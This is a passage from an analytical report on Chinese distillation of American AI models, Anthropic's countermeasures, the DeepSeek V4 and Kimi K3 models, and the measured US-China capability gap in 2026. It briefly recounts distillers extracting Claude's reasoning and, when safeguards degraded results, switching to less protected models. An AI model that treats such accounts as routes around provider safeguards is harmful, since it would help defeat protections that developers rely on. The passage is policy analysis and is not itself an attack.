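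Chinese researchers have also described distilling American models in their own papers, which are better evidence that it happens than a competitor's accusation. Reuters' November review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by The Straits Times, found several cases besides the small Shanghai Jiao Tong University project. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, then training a smaller model on the plans. These papers show that distilling American models is ordinary practice in Chinese research, but the models distilled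 were older, and the papers do not support Anthropic's figures of tens of millions of exchanges.

### Reasoning, grading and agentic coding

Most of the later campaigns sought reasoning traces. Claude shows users at most a summary of its reasoning, so a company that trains only on the visible output misses many of the steps. The models distilled from R1 were trained on its full traces.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. This is most useful for tasks such as writing or open-ended analysis, where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek had already used V3 in a similar role when training R1, so Claude would be a stronger replacement.

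In agentic coding, a model works on a software project over many steps, reading files, changing them and running tests. Reinforcement learning is slow on such tasks, as DeepSeek found with R1. Training on records of a stronger model completing them lets a developer skip many of the failed attempts that reinforcement learning involves. The demand for coding data is therefore what one would expect from companies with too few chips for long reinforcement learning runs.

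Some of the traffic had other purposes. DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to study model designs. Such help with research and engineering could speed up a developer's work even if the developer never trained a model on Claude's answers.

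Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. Some of the conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent to Claude contained their users' personal or company information.

### Replies from China

Few of the accused companies have replied in public. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter and did not respond to those about the November review. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment in October. DeepSeek had already said in its 2025 Nature supplement that its own models wrote R1's reasoning examples, but that statement concerned an earlier model.

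A US official told Reuters that in July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the collection might be intellectual property theft. According to the official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is a standard technique that American developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The American side complains that the Chinese companies used deception and broke the terms of service, which forbid training competing models on the output without permission. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese researchers mostly see nothing unethical in it, since American developers built their own models on text taken freely from the internet. A commentary from Fudan University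 in Shanghai argues that the American campaign reflects unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

In January eight Chinese government agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that supports distilling models for industrial use. The documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, so they may expect rules on the subject.

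### The American policy response

American policy has so far been mostly warnings and proposals. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* says the April memo promised to share intelligence with American developers and look at ways to hold distillers accountable. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require government assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

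Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that the export controls on chips do not cover this use of models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank policy memo, recommends that Washington add penalties and take account of the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that tighter chip controls would therefore limit it.

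Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, is more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by making American models harder for ordinary customers to use or taking staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She recommended helping developers share information about all kinds of misuse. Developers' lawyers currently advise them to limit such cooperation because it could break antitrust law, but the Justice Department could remove that worry by issuing guidance.

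### Anthropic's safeguards and their cost

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had led to distillers extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This figure does not measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect.

Some of the safeguards protect Claude's reasoning. Claude now summarises its working, and Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between conversations and accounts. An automatic filter also checks for attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Other safeguards make repeated attempts harder or more expensive. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign, and since 24 September it has charged for certain blocked requests, as Clubic's *Anthropic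 pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports.

The claimed reduction is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so if a distiller found a less visible method, the safeguards would look more effective than they are. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will work.

A 99% reduction would still leave a useful amount of data if it applied evenly to everything the companies collected. It would cut 180 million exchanges to 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. But those 1.8 million would be divided among several companies, and fewer of them would include the full reasoning.

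Distillers can also move to another developer's models. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, while preparing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu switched to another American developer's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, which its staff thought were less well protected. One company's safeguards will therefore have less effect if its competitors do not match them. A US government centre later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It's unclear how much of that ability came from distillation.

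The safeguards cost Anthropic money because distillers are also customers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5% to 7% of its revenue. The company has said that it turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic. If the figures are right, this is a large sacrifice, which suggests that Anthropic believes distillation helps its competitors.

Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Software developers sometimes edit the earlier part of a conversation before asking Claude to continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, says that new accounts cannot edit the text around Claude's recorded reasoning on several recent models, and that no account can on the newest ones. Several developers had to change their software as a result, according to Clubic.

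### What 180 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's counts are easier to judge as tokens. It doesn't give the average length of an exchange, but the examples that R1's students trained on averaged 5,355 tokens, so 5,000 is a reasonable assumption. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. For DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure:

150,000 × 5,000 = 7.5 × 10⁸ tokens ≈ 0.005% of V3's pretraining tokens

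For the September total:

180 million × 5,000 = 9 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 6% of V3's pretraining tokens

The 6% covers five competing companies together. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 5%, Moonshot's 23 million to 0.8% and DeepSeek's 12.1 million to 0.4%.

Training on these tokens would take little compute. Training a model of V3's size once through all 180 million exchanges would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of thumb for pretraining. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical run at the start, that would take about eight days on 750 H100s, roughly the number at which the November rule on rented chips begins to require a licence. This weakens Anthropic's argument that chip controls limit distillation directly. The controls matter more for pretraining a good base model and for any reinforcement learning that follows.

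Token counts are a poor guide to how much the student models learned. The 800,000 examples from R1's training contain only 0.03% as many tokens as V3's pretraining data, but training on them raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. A token of well-chosen reasoning can evidently improve a model's mathematics far more than a token from an average web page. So even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful, since that is almost a fifth of the number of R1 examples.

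The token count is even less informative when Claude grades a student model's answers. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but that can be enough to learn from, since R1-Zero learned from a single score for each attempt. If Claude graded a million answers, the grades would add almost nothing to the token count, but the student could learn from every attempt.

Other considerations suggest that the count exaggerates the effect. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot kept some, but perhaps not all, of the answers it passed on to customers. Many exchanges probably also covered similar tasks, so a student model would have learned much less from the last 50 million than from the first million.

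The assumed length is also uncertain. A coding agent usually sends a new request for each step, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges, each containing much of the earlier conversation. Anthropic referred to trillions of tokens turned away, which is more than the 0.9 trillion calculated above for all five companies, so the average exchange may have been longer than 5,000 tokens. But the turned-away traffic probably included ordinary requests from the resellers' other customers, and the figure may count prompts as well as answers.

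The effect also depends on what the company would have done without Claude. If a developer's own model can write examples that are nearly as good, a developer that loses access to Claude loses some quality and must spend some chip time generating and checking the examples itself. If it has no comparable model, it must find solutions by reinforcement learning or pay experts to write them. Measuring the difference would require training the same base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once with the best available substitute. No company has published such a test for a large Chinese model.

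### How much of China's progress it explains

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has made the clearest numerical estimate of how much distillation helps. Hindustan Times puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones and reports Khan's view that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be worth up to three to six months of progress. The newspaper doesn't explain how Khan reached his estimate.

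The capability equation used earlier to calculate how far a developer with less compute falls behind can turn those months into compute. Frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and each unit of ln *F* adds 0.168. A gain of *t* years is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by:

k = e^(0.55 × t / 0.168)

Three months gives a factor of about 2.3, and six months gives about 5. So if Khan is right, distillation helps a Chinese developer about as much as having two to five times the training compute. This is a rough conversion of an already rough estimate. The benefit would be large, though smaller than the difference in chip stocks between the two countries.

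Toner told the Senate committee that several other factors were "at least as important" as distillation to China's progress, including the skill of Chinese engineers and other ways of obtaining American secrets. She said a developer can use distillation to produce training data or skip some stages of training, but not to copy a whole model. She also mentioned a recent breach in which hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American developers. Much of the stolen data could probably be used to train advanced models.

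She testified in April, when the largest public count was Anthropic's 16 million exchanges. The September figures are more than ten times higher, so the case for a large effect is now stronger than it was then. But her main argument was that a company needs a capable base model and good engineers before any of the data is useful, and that does not depend on the count.

Anthropic attributes more of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation. In February it wrote that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it said that its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it did not publish the size of those gains. This conclusion also helps Anthropic politically, because progress that depends on American models is weaker evidence that China can get around the chip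 controls through better engineering.

The timing of China's progress fits Toner's view better. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index, as SCSP approximates it, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Much of the catching up happened before R1 came out, while Anthropic's dated counts all come from March to July 2026. Chinese developers could have trained on answers from GPT-4 and similar models during the earlier period, but nobody has counted how many they collected. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap does not prove that distillation narrowed it.

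Distillation may matter more now than it did then. American developers spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Distillers can learn from the results without repeating most of the failed attempts, but only from models they can access. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its most capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public.

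Some Chinese models write measurably like American ones, and occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because a model can also learn from American models' answers on ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek's V3 may have done.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the nearest thing to a test of how much distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in Hindustan Times, he argued that distillation could help a company keep catching up with the leading models but would make it hard to overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it did not use distillation. The company has other sources of revenue and can afford to offer weaker models for a while, unlike many of its Chinese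 competitors.

His admission is valuable because it came from inside a large Chinese developer and was unflattering to the company. But it reached the public second-hand and didn't include a number. ByteDance may also have been behind for other reasons, and a decision to avoid distillation would be a convenient explanation. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who distilled OpenAI's o1 also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work in the long term.

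A benefit of a few months, as Khan suggests, fits this evidence reasonably well. ByteDance would notice losing a benefit of that size, but most of the catching up since 2023 would still have other causes. Anthropic's safeguards could provide a better test. If they hold and other American developers adopt similar ones, Khan's estimate implies that Chinese models should fall up to three to six months further behind. However, the United States tightened its rules on rented chips only five weeks after Anthropic announced the safeguards, so a wider gap would have at least two possible causes.

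## DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the size of the gap in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to V3, on 24 April 2026. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights later that month. Both companies wrote technical reports, so these models are good evidence of what Chinese developers could build after more than three years of chip controls. Both models came close enough to the frontier that the remaining gap depends heavily on how one measures it.

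### Size and training compute

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active, according to Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026). All three are mixture-of-experts models like V3, but each uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than V3 does.

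| | DeepSeek-V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Active share | 5.5% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Experts the router picks per layer | 8 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 33 trillion (assumed) |
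| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (guess) |

The compute figures come from the rule of thumb for pretraining. For V4-Pro:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figures for both V4 models. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives no token count, so the table's estimate for K3 uses V4-Pro's token count. The estimate would be 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with half as many tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 50% more.

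DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken about 160 days to pretrain V4-Pro at the speed it reached with V3. If the guess for K3 is right, 10,000 H100s could have pretrained it in about two months. On 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November rule on rented chips, pretraining V4-Pro would take a year and pretraining K3 would take more than two years.

V4-Pro also provides a check on the estimates of catch-up progress. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a study of how models reason, lists it at 149.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had scored 150.0 in August 2025. V4-Pro came within a point of that score eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 15× a year, in the middle of the 10× to 20× range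 that seemed most reasonable earlier.

The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative" and other baselines give very different results. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 with an equally speculative 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 times V4-Pro's compute. That baseline would imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by more than 100× a year.

Moonshot reports a much slower improvement over its own earlier work. It says the new design, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Nobody outside Moonshot has checked this number, but a company has little reason to understate it. It is lower than 10× or 15× partly because it measures Moonshot's progress in training a stronger model, which is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up progress.

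Epoch AI estimates that K2's training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the guess above is right, K3 took about seven times as much, and more of its improvement from pretraining came from extra compute than from greater efficiency. That makes K3 a poor example of catching up without more chips.

### Cheaper attention for long texts

Many of the new methods reduce the cost of working with very long texts, which matters because reasoning models and coding agents can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. V4 instead alternates between two kinds of layer:

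- Layers with *compressed sparse attention* reduce the stored keys and values to one entry for every 4 tokens. A small scoring network then picks the most relevant entries (1,024 of them in V4-Pro), and the model attends only to those.
- Layers with *heavily compressed attention* keep one entry for every 128 tokens and attend to all of them.

In a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's sparse layers select 1,024 entries from about 250,000, and its heavily compressed layers use about 7,800. Every layer also uses the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

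At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per generated token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. The figures for V4-Flash are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller for short texts. They are mostly in inference compute, so they help a developer with few chips serve users and generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

K3's version, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a running summary of the earlier text, and old information gradually fades from it. Its predecessor did part of this calculation slowly because some numbers could grow too large for the 16-bit format that a chip's fastest circuits use. Moonshot limited how quickly information can fade, which keeps the numbers within range. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of independent notes on the technical report by Diogenes / Oratis, this change made use of the hardware about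 ten times more efficient, presumably for this calculation and not for the whole training run.

### Training a trillion-parameter model

V4's training was less smooth than V3's, because the model's prediction error sometimes jumped. Going back to a saved version fixed each jump but didn't prevent later ones. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse.

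DeepSeek stopped them with two changes. It capped the extreme values, and for a while after each jump it had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which broke the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. The second change slows training by about 20% while it is on, but the software switches it on only when needed. DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why either change works. Such problems do more harm when chips are scarce, because every repeated stretch of training uses time that the developer could have spent on experiments.

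Both companies used variants of Muon, an algorithm for updating parameters that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. DeepSeek chose it because models learn faster and train more stably with it. V4 also carries four parallel streams of information from layer to layer, where most models have one, and has limits that keep the signal from growing along the way. This made a stage of the training pipeline take 6.7% longer.

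DeepSeek again reduced the delays caused by slow links between chips. Its new software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on one group while data for the next is still arriving. It runs inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that does these steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also dropped V3's rule that each token could be sent to at most four servers.

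*DeepSeek-V4* reports that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second in V4-Pro's expert layers, and that links faster than this bring little benefit. This further weakens export controls that target link speed.

Both models store most or all of their expert parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory, and their developers trained them to tolerate the lost precision. At half a byte per parameter, K3 still takes up about 1.4 TB, more than 17 H100s can hold. Moonshot recommends running it on systems with at least 64 closely connected chips.

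The two companies also post-trained their models in similar ways. DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers. Diogenes / Oratis describe the same approach for K3, with nine specialists. A company that distils its own specialists does not need access to an American model for this step, though it might still use outputs from American models in the earlier fine-tuning.

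### Nvidia or Huawei

It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. Tom's Hardware wrote at the launch that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Gizchina pointed out that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training hardware. Huawei announced that its Ascend systems support V4, but this refers to running the model, which is easier than training it.

A Huawei-led team later claimed to have post-trained both V4 models on Ascend 910C chips, updating every parameter. A separate Tom's Hardware article called this a genuine result for Huawei but noted that it does not show the chips can pretrain a frontier model. The article also cited an earlier report that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for a planned model, R2, on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

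Judging by the technical report, DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for at least part of V4's pretraining. DeepSeek tested its software for the expert layers on both companies' chips, but published the version for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The report also describes much of the training software in terms of Nvidia's hardware, and DeepSeek checked that some of its code gives exactly the same results as code written for CUDA. If V4 was pretrained partly on Nvidia chips, it is not yet evidence that a developer can do without them.

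Even less information is available about K3. Moonshot's launch announcement doesn't name the training chips. It mentions tests of K3 on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from an unnamed alternative supplier. Moonshot also ran one benchmark on H20s, although the benchmark's official version uses H100s. These details show some of the chips the company had available, but not which ones it used to train K3.

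### What the chip shortage cost

The shortage of chips most clearly limited DeepSeek's ability to serve users. When the company launched V4-Pro, it acknowledged that a lack of high-end computing power was limiting how much of the service it could offer, Gizchina reported. DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price later in the year as Huawei produced more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026). It was evidently counting on Huawei's chips for inference, whatever chips it had used for training.

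Moonshot also ran short of compute after K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens. V4-Pro had launched at $3.48, when the leading American models charged $25 to $30. K3 has twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, which explains part of the difference, but Moonshot also had little reason to charge less while it was turning customers away.

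The evidence on V4's delay is second-hand. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which linked the delay to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend. 36Kr also mentioned changes in the company's decision-making and a serious training failure in mid-2025, which may have been the failed R2 run. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so it is impossible to say how many months the move to Ascend added.

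Both models also trail the best American ones on some tests of knowledge. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4-Pro is behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on such tests, and it attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% against 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 44.5%. A model needs more parameters and more training tokens to store more facts, and both require more compute, so a shortage of chips plausibly contributes to this weakness.

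### Two ways to express a gap in months

Most published figures for the gap are *backward-looking lags*, meaning the time since the frontier first reached the trailing model's current score. They do not directly measure how long the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier.

If both sides improve at a steady rate, the two quantities are:

backward-looking lag = *D* / *r*(leader)

time to reach today's frontier = *D* / *r*(follower)

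Here *D* is the current gap in points, and *r* is the number of points the leader or the follower gains per year. The two times are equal only if the leader and the follower improve at the same rate.

*Reasoning is topologically simple* gives K3's ECI score as 157.4. The frontier first reached that level on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so K3 was about 4.4 months behind when it launched in July. By then the frontier was near 163, so *D* was about 5.6 points.

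Moonshot's best score had risen from 140.6 to 157.4 in the year since K2, a gain of 16.8 points. If Moonshot kept up that pace, it would reach 163 in:

5.6 / 16.8 = 0.33 years, or 4 months

At half that pace, it would need eight months, although K3's backward-looking lag would still be 4.4 months. The forward calculation is more relevant to how quickly a gap can close, but it requires forecasting the follower's progress. K2's score also came before Moonshot had released a reasoning version of the model, so the company cannot repeat part of the 16.8-point gain.

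The lag also grows by a day every day until a better trailing model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a figure calculated on launch day makes the lag look as small as possible. In November, K3 still had the highest score on the list in *Reasoning is topologically simple*. The list is not a complete ranking, but if no other open-weight model had passed K3 by then, the lag had grown to eight months.

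V4 was further behind than K3. V4-Pro scored 149.1, level with the frontier of August 2025, so it lagged by eight and a half months. An updated version, V4 Pro 0813, scored 155.3, a gain of about six points in less than four months. If the number in its name stands for 13 August, it was about six months behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which had scored 155.9 in February. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, most of the gain came from post-training, which usually takes much less compute than pretraining.

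DeepSeek itself estimated a much shorter gap for the April model. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro's strongest setting three to six months behind the frontier, because on standard reasoning tests it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on the ECI, both models that the paper says V4-Pro beat score more than four points higher than V4-Pro.

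DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work agree better with the ECI. In those tests, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which score 147.2 and 149.9 on the index. Opus 4.5 came out only five months before V4-Pro, but it was not the first model at its level. A follower's lag looks shorter when measured from a recent model of similar ability than from the first model to reach that ability.

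### What the measurements show

Epoch AI has published the most systematic estimates of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has published one for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
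| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The rise from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind. The two periods differ greatly in length, and the second contains only a few important releases. The second period also ends before K3, so it cannot show whether K3 narrowed the gap.

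Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up matters more than that one-month difference. ECI scores have a wide margin of error. The 90% range for GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, runs from 155.1 to 165.4. Epoch AI therefore draws many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each one. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open model beats it in at least 5% of these samples.

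This rule favours the follower when scores are close. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. The rule also matters for K3. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scored 158.2, less than a point above K3. The margins of error are so wide that K3 would very probably count as level with GPT-5.5 under this rule, which would cut K3's lag at launch from 4.4 months to about 2.8 months or less.

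Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that it averaged 8 during the first five months of 2026, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. It compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Anyone who takes "four months behind" to mean "almost as good as the current best" will therefore underestimate the difference. Six months is probably a fairer summary of Epoch AI's data for that period.

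### Why the measures disagree

The estimates disagree partly because some cover Chinese models and others cover open-weight models, and these groups only partly overlap. In 2023 and 2024 some of the best open models, such as Meta's Llama, were American, so open models' lag could be short while Chinese developers were still far behind. The Chinese average includes those years, which helps explain its range of 4 to 14 months. By 2026 most of the leading open models were Chinese, so the two comparisons should now give more similar results.

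The gap between the best open and closed models can also depend on a single company. K3 scored 57.1 points at launch on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had 51.1. Without K3, the best open model would have been 8.8 points behind Fable 5 instead of 2.8.

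Public benchmarks probably understate how far the followers lag. Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open models train more aggressively for the tasks in these benchmarks. On private tests, whose questions the developers have never seen, researchers have found lags almost twice as long as on public ones. If that ratio held for Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months, the real lag would be close to a year. It may not hold, because a private test usually covers a narrower set of skills than an index that combines many benchmarks.

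*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) found a lag of about a year in an experiment with the board game Risk. Two copies of Kimi played against two copies of an older American model, with time limits. Kimi did about as well as GPT-4.1 and slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older than the latest Kimi, K2.6. On the ECI, K2.6 is 14 points ahead of GPT-4.1.

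Benchmarks may overstate Kimi's ability to act in unfamiliar situations, as the paper argues. But timed games of Risk also reward speed, and GPT-5.1 beat several newer OpenAI models in the same experiment. A test that ranks a company's older model above its successors is a poor measure of general capability, so this result shows only that the lag can be much longer on some tasks than on the ECI.

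Kimi K3 does better at coding, where Moonshot has concentrated its training. Hours after its launch, it became the first open model to top WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of models' coding. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 42% on SWE Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, against 35% for Fable 5 and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval-AA, a broader test of professional work, it trailed both. Moonshot says K3's user experience is still noticeably worse than that of the two American models.

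Safety restrictions can also distort such comparisons. When Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Moonshot notes that this happened on 35% of the tasks in one of its comparisons and may have lowered Fable 5's score. The score with restrictions in place is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the models, but it understates what Anthropic can build.

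The leading companies also keep some of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI can only include models with enough public results, so the frontier it measures may be behind the real one. Open-weight developers may hold models back too, but they have less reason to, because they attract users by publishing good models. Leaving out private models therefore probably makes the measured lag too short.

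The cyber results are more consistent. AISI's range of four to seven months overlaps with Epoch AI's six to seven, and both are a little longer than the general lag of four months. But the best open model for general use is not necessarily the best for cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 scores 155.6 on the ECI, below K3, yet a US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. A lag measured on relevant tasks is more useful for assessing a particular danger than one from a general index.

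A reasonable estimate is that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best released American ones in 2026. The gap was about four months for a strong new model on public benchmarks, and up to eight after allowing for private tests and the months between major releases. The lag behind the leading developers' unreleased models was probably longer.

### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

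The average lag has changed little since 2023, which some people take as proof that Chinese developers can keep up on their own and others as proof that they only copy. Neither conclusion follows. Suppose frontier capability rises by *r* points a year and the follower is always *L* years behind:

frontier(*t*) = *r* × *t*

follower(*t*) = *r* × (*t* − *L*)

An independent developer with less compute would produce this pattern. The developer in the earlier calculation, for example, had a tenth of the leader's compute and stayed about eight months behind.

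A developer that depended entirely on the leaders would produce the same graph of scores as the independent developer. It would wait for each new model, learn from that model's outputs and whatever became known about its design, and release something similar *L* years later. When the leaders sped up, it would speed up too.

V4 and K3 offer some evidence that their developers have independent ability. Their attention designs and solutions to unstable training are real engineering work, and both companies explain them in enough detail for others to check. Compute also seems to have mattered. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3 had 16 months earlier, while K3 may have taken seven times as much as K2 had a year earlier, and K3 ended up closer to the frontier. This fits the view that the developers were limited mainly by chips, but the comparison covers only two companies and relies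 on a guess about K3's compute.

There is also evidence that followers depend on the leaders, including Anthropic's allegations against both companies and Khan's estimate of how much distillation helps. Even a follower that distils nothing benefits from the leaders' example. We can't tell from published scores, for instance, how much longer R1 would have taken if OpenAI had not released o1 first.

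The most likely explanation is a mixture of Chinese developers' own ability and their access to American models. They can clearly train strong models and improve the methods, but they have done so while stronger American models were available to study and distil. An open-weight model that set a new ECI record ahead of every closed model would be much better evidence that they don't depend on that access, but K3 launched more than five points below the record.

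## Released weights as a permanent minimum

Chinese developers could lose access to new American models, but nobody could take back weights that are already public. The *open-weight floor* is the capability that stays available to anyone with enough chips to run the best released models. In late November 2026 the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3 whose weights Moonshot published on 5 November. If all AI development had stopped that month, anyone with a few servers could have kept using K3.1 Pro indefinitely.

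### Why nobody can recall a released model

Users download a model's weights, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and load them into free software, which can then run the model without an internet connection. The developer can't see who is using the model, refuse a request or switch it off. Anthropic can ban a Claude user only because every request to Claude passes through servers it controls.

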